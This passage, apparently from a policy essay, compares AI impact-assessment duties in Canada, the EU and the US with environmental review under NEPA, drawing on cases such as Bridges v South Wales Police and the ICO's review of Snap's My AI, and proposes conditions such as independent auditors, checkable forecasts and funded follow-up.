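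All eight justices who took part voted to reverse the appeals court, though The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* (2025) notes that they split five to three over the reasons. The majority held that courts should largely defer to an agency on what to study and in how much detail, and that the board could leave out the effects of separate projects such as oil wells. The Court added that a deficient statement does not necessarily undo an approval, unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after further study. Opponents may therefore have to argue about what the agency would have decided if its review had been more thorough.

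The ruling does not apply to AI assessments, but they raise the same question. In the earlier example, a stopped payment led to a refused loan through a landlord's software and a bank's. An office could say that those two systems are separate projects outside its control. It would be right that it doesn't control them, but then no assessment would include the refused loan. Kranz and Perls (2025) raise a similar concern about environmental reviews in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, and point out that agencies must still study a project's own distant effects, such as pollution that flows downriver.

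Strict court review also had drawbacks. The railway board approved the line in December 2021, and construction had not begun by May 2025. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, highlights the Court's complaint that aggressive judges had "slowed down or blocked many projects" and led agencies to write ever longer statements. Schiff and Yates welcome the ruling because they think some lower courts had turned a duty to study into "a powerful tool to defeat major infrastructure projects".

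The evidence that the procedure improved projects is mostly anecdotal. Kranz and Perls believe that courts and federal rules improved agencies' decisions in many cases, but offer no figures. In 1992 James Watkins, the US energy secretary, told a congressional committee "thank God for NEPA", the National Environmental Policy Act. He said there had been heavy pressure to choose a technology for producing tritium, a material used in nuclear weapons, and that the choice would have been wrong for the country. A cabinet member had no obvious reason to praise a law that slowed him down, so his praise is better evidence than an environmental group's would be. But defenders of the law remember such cases, and nobody keeps a list of the impact statements that changed nothing, so these anecdotes don't show how often the procedure helped.

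In February 2025 the White House withdrew the rules that had coordinated environmental reviews across the government, and the Interior Department later introduced a 28-day procedure for some energy projects, where agencies ordinarily have two years. Researchers could test the effects of shorter reviews by comparing projects from before and after these changes, but they would struggle to separate those effects from the effects of the new administration's other policies, and some of the damage would take years to appear. Kranz and Perls also warn that shorter reviews with less public comment could lead to more lawsuits and even longer delays.

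A purely procedural duty can apparently help an official who already wants to make a good decision, and fear of a court case can give a reluctant official a reason to try. Six conditions would make AI assessments depend less on the official's goodwill: outside influence over the questions, predictions that someone can check, independent review, publication with a say for affected people, the power to delay or stop a system, and money for follow-up.

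### Who sets the questions

An operator that controls the scope can leave out its biggest problem, as X did when it omitted Grok from three annual reports. It can also define the problem too narrowly. Data & Society points out that algorithms can do harm by working as intended. Police can arrest the wrong person because of a face recognition error, but accurate face recognition can also frighten people away from a lawful protest. An assessor who asks only how often the software is wrong will miss the second harm.

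The best direct evidence comes from the small classroom trial described earlier, in which students noticed the harms mentioned on their form and tended to overlook others. A regulator could therefore set a minimum list of questions for each type of system. Selbst's objection to fixed lists is sound, so the form should also include open-ended questions, and outsiders should be able to add their own. For example, a claimants' group might ask how many tenants fall behind on rent in the first two weeks of a suspension.

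Every added question takes time, and most people won't read 3,600 pages about a railway. One compromise is to let outsiders add a fixed number of questions, perhaps five. They would have to choose the most important ones, and the operator could not complain that the list was endless.

### Predictions that can turn out wrong

Instead of rating a harm "possible" or "moderate", the welfare office could predict that 25% to 35% of flagged claims will be honest in the first three months, and that caseworkers will catch at least half of the false alarms. If it wants to predict whether particular harms will happen, it can give each one a probability and later calculate a Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy:

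score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the assessor gave, and o is 1 if the harm happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an assessor lists ten harms and two of them happen.

| Probability given to each harm | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

Two of the ten possible harms happened, so the assessor who gave each a 20% chance did best. The one who said 5% was too reassuring, and the one who said 50% was too alarming. Ten harms are far too few to judge an assessor fairly, but one who works on forty assessments a year would soon have a meaningful record.

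This condition adds little work, since the office has to think about likelihood anyway. The main drawback is that definite predictions expose the operator to blame, so it may predict only things it is sure of. A regulator can reduce that temptation by requiring every assessor to forecast certain outcomes. It should also let operators record when they acted on a warning, because otherwise a harm they prevented will look like a bad forecast, as it did in some audits of environmental statements.

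### Reviewers the operator does not choose

An independent reviewer can catch mistakes that the operator has an interest in overlooking. Metcalf and colleagues describe Gender Shades, a project in which researchers with no ties to the companies they tested found that commercial face analysis software was least accurate for women with darker skin. A year later, those companies' products were significantly less biased than products from companies the researchers had not tested. The researchers had not chosen the companies at random, and the bad publicity may have mattered more than the test, but the comparison suggests that outside scrutiny can change a product.

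Assessors struggle to stay independent when the operator pays them. Selbst doubts that a market of private assessors would solve this, because they would depend on the industry for money and would gain business from a reputation for being friendly to it.

In 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues published a randomised trial from the Indian state of Gujarat that shows how serious this problem can be and how to reduce it. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just under the legal limit when the true levels were higher. The researchers assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their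 pollution.

Reviewing an AI assessment is harder than measuring smoke, because two honest reviewers could disagree about whether the assessment addressed a risk adequately. But the method of payment is easy to copy. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms choose and pay their own auditors. A regulator could instead collect the same fees and assign the auditors itself. It would need enough qualified people, who may not exist yet for the most advanced models, and would have to protect companies' trade secrets.

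### Publishing early enough to matter

Affected people often know things that the operator does not. In the late 1990s, comments on a draft environmental statement for the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory led officials to add an analysis of wildfires. The laboratory then cleared trees near buildings that held radioactive material, and those buildings survived when a large fire reached the site in May 2000. Defenders of environmental review like to cite this case, so it is hardly typical, but it shows that a comment can help if it arrives while the operator can still act on it.

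Publishing an assessment after launch is much less useful for this purpose. In San José, local groups raised their concerns during the assessment, but the city changed course only after a newspaper published similar concerns. Article 27 of the AI Act does even less to include such groups, because legislators dropped the Parliament's proposal to involve representatives of affected people.

Consultation takes time and can burden the people consulted. A claimant who misses a morning's work to explain how a stopped payment affects her rent is doing skilled work for the office, and Metcalf and colleagues think organisations should pay for such expertise. The office also has to keep some details secret, such as exactly what triggers a high fraud score, because fraudsters could use them to avoid detection. It can still publish its error rates, safeguards and appeal routes, and give the full assessment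 to a reviewer.

Selbst makes a stronger argument against requiring this of private companies, which is that public comment is slow and people accept that burden more readily for a government than for a business. A reasonable compromise would require full public consultation for systems that decide on benefits, policing or immigration, and a published summary with a private report to the regulator for the rest. The drawback is that bank customers would have less say than benefit claimants over systems that can affect them just as seriously.

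### The power to stop a system

Reviewers and commenters can do little if the operator is free to ignore them. In two British cases, by contrast, an outside authority examined an assessment and could act on what it found.

From 2017, South Wales Police used cameras in public places to compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed that the cameras had scanned him twice. A lower court found the police's data protection impact assessment adequate in 2019, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in *R (Bridges) v. South Wales Police* in August 2020.

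The judges ruled that the police had left individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where to use the cameras. The assessment was inadequate because it was written on the assumption that the scheme respected people's privacy rights, and so did not deal with this risk. The police had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons, but the judges held that this did not release the police from their duty to check. A deployer that rents its software could easily be in the same position.

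Bridges did not win on every point. The judges accepted that the scheme's benefits had outweighed its effect on him, and they did not ban face recognition. The police stopped using the live system for a time. The National Physical Laboratory later tested the software and found no significant differences by race or sex at the setting the police used, but more false matches for Black people at some lower settings. This gave the police the information that a proper assessment would have required in 2017, and they have since resumed using live face recognition.

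The case took years, and Bridges had the support of the campaign group Liberty. Most people who walk past a camera don't have the time or the lawyers to bring such a case. A regulator can act without waiting for someone to sue, as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection authority, did with the company Snap.

Snap launched a chatbot called My AI, built on OpenAI's technology, for paying Snapchat users in February 2023 and for all its British users in April. In October the ICO provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the privacy risks before the launch, particularly for users aged 13 to 17. It warned that it might order Snap to stop processing British users' data for My AI until the company had done a proper assessment. Snap revised the assessment in November. In May 2024 the ICO closed the case, satisfied that Snap had reviewed the risks more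 thoroughly and had suitable safeguards.

The threat of being stopped evidently produced a better assessment without a lawsuit, but it is less clear how much it changed the chatbot. My AI also remained available throughout, so teenagers used it for months under an assessment that the regulator thought inadequate.

A regulator could make assessment more than a formality by requiring a short waiting period. The operator would submit its assessment 30 days before launch and could go ahead unless the regulator objected. Suppose a system would save an office $200,000 a month. Suppose also that one such system in ten has a serious flaw that would cost people $500,000 a month for six months before anyone noticed, and that the regulator would find half of these flaws. On average, the wait prevents 0.1 × 0.5 × $3 million = $150,000 of harm, which is less than the $200,000 in savings the office loses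 by waiting. If one system in five has such a flaw, the wait prevents $300,000 of harm and is worthwhile. It therefore makes sense to reserve waiting periods for the riskiest kinds of system, especially since a regulator that receives thousands of assessments could not read them all in 30 days.

### Paying for the check afterwards

A new AI system, like most environmental projects, is likely to have no money set aside for follow-up, because the budget usually covers only its purchase and launch. But the other conditions depend on follow-up. Nobody can score a prediction without checking what happened, and a regulator that reads only about plans will learn much less than Selbst hopes.

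The welfare office's monthly re-examination of flagged claims takes 400 hours, which at $40 an hour comes to $192,000 a year. If the average payment is $200 a week, the office wrongly withholds $3.6 million a year from honest claimants, at least temporarily. The re-examination therefore costs about 5% of the amount withheld, without counting any debts or evictions.

The office pays for monitoring while claimants get most of the benefit, so monitoring will look easy to cut when the office's budget shrinks. A law could prevent this by making permission to use the system lapse if monitoring stops, or by requiring the operator to set aside the first three years' funding before launch. Small offices would need to share the cost, or they might give up useful software because they could not afford to monitor it.

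Regulators also need money, and the Digital Services Act charges the largest platforms an annual fee for the Commission's supervision. This is the best funding arrangement among the four duties compared here. It probably helps explain why the Commission could study several years of Meta's reports and notice that the risk from scam advertisements had hardly changed.

### How the four duties compare

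The table rates the Canadian, European and American duties on the six conditions. The ratings are judgements about the rules as written, and practice can be much worse, as the blank entries in the American inventory suggest. The DSA rates highest overall, largely because the Commission can impose heavy fines and has money to investigate. Predictions get the lowest ratings across the four duties combined, although this is one of the easiest conditions to meet. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, for example, could add a few forecasts to its questionnaire without new legislation.

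| Condition | Canada: Directive | EU: AI Act, Article 27 | EU: DSA | US: M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope not set by the assessed party | Moderate: central questionnaire, but the department describes the system | Moderate: the law lists the topics, but the deployer identifies the risks | Moderate: the law names the risks, and the Commission can challenge omissions | Weak: the agency decides whether its system is high-impact |
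| Predictions that can be checked | Weak: points instead of forecasts | Weak: no estimate of likelihood required | Weak: no measurable forecasts required | Weak to moderate: metrics or analysis for benefits, but not for harms |
| Independent review | Moderate: outside experts from Level II upwards | Weak: the regulator receives the results but need not review them | Moderate: yearly audit, but the company chooses and pays the auditor | Weak to moderate: a reviewer from the same agency |
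| Publication and a say for affected people | Moderate: published before launch, with no right to challenge | Weak: a public summary from some authorities, and no duty to consult | Weak to moderate: published late, after the audit | Weak: assessments not published |
| Power to delay or stop use | Moderate: senior approval at Levels III and IV, within government | Weak to moderate: no approval needed, though regulators can act against dangerous systems | Strong: large fines and emergency measures | Moderate: the agency must stop non-compliant uses, but can grant itself waivers |
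| Funded follow-up | Moderate: scheduled reviews, without dedicated money | Weak: the deployer decides when to update | Strong: yearly assessment, and fees that pay for supervision | Moderate: periodic reassessment, without dedicated money |
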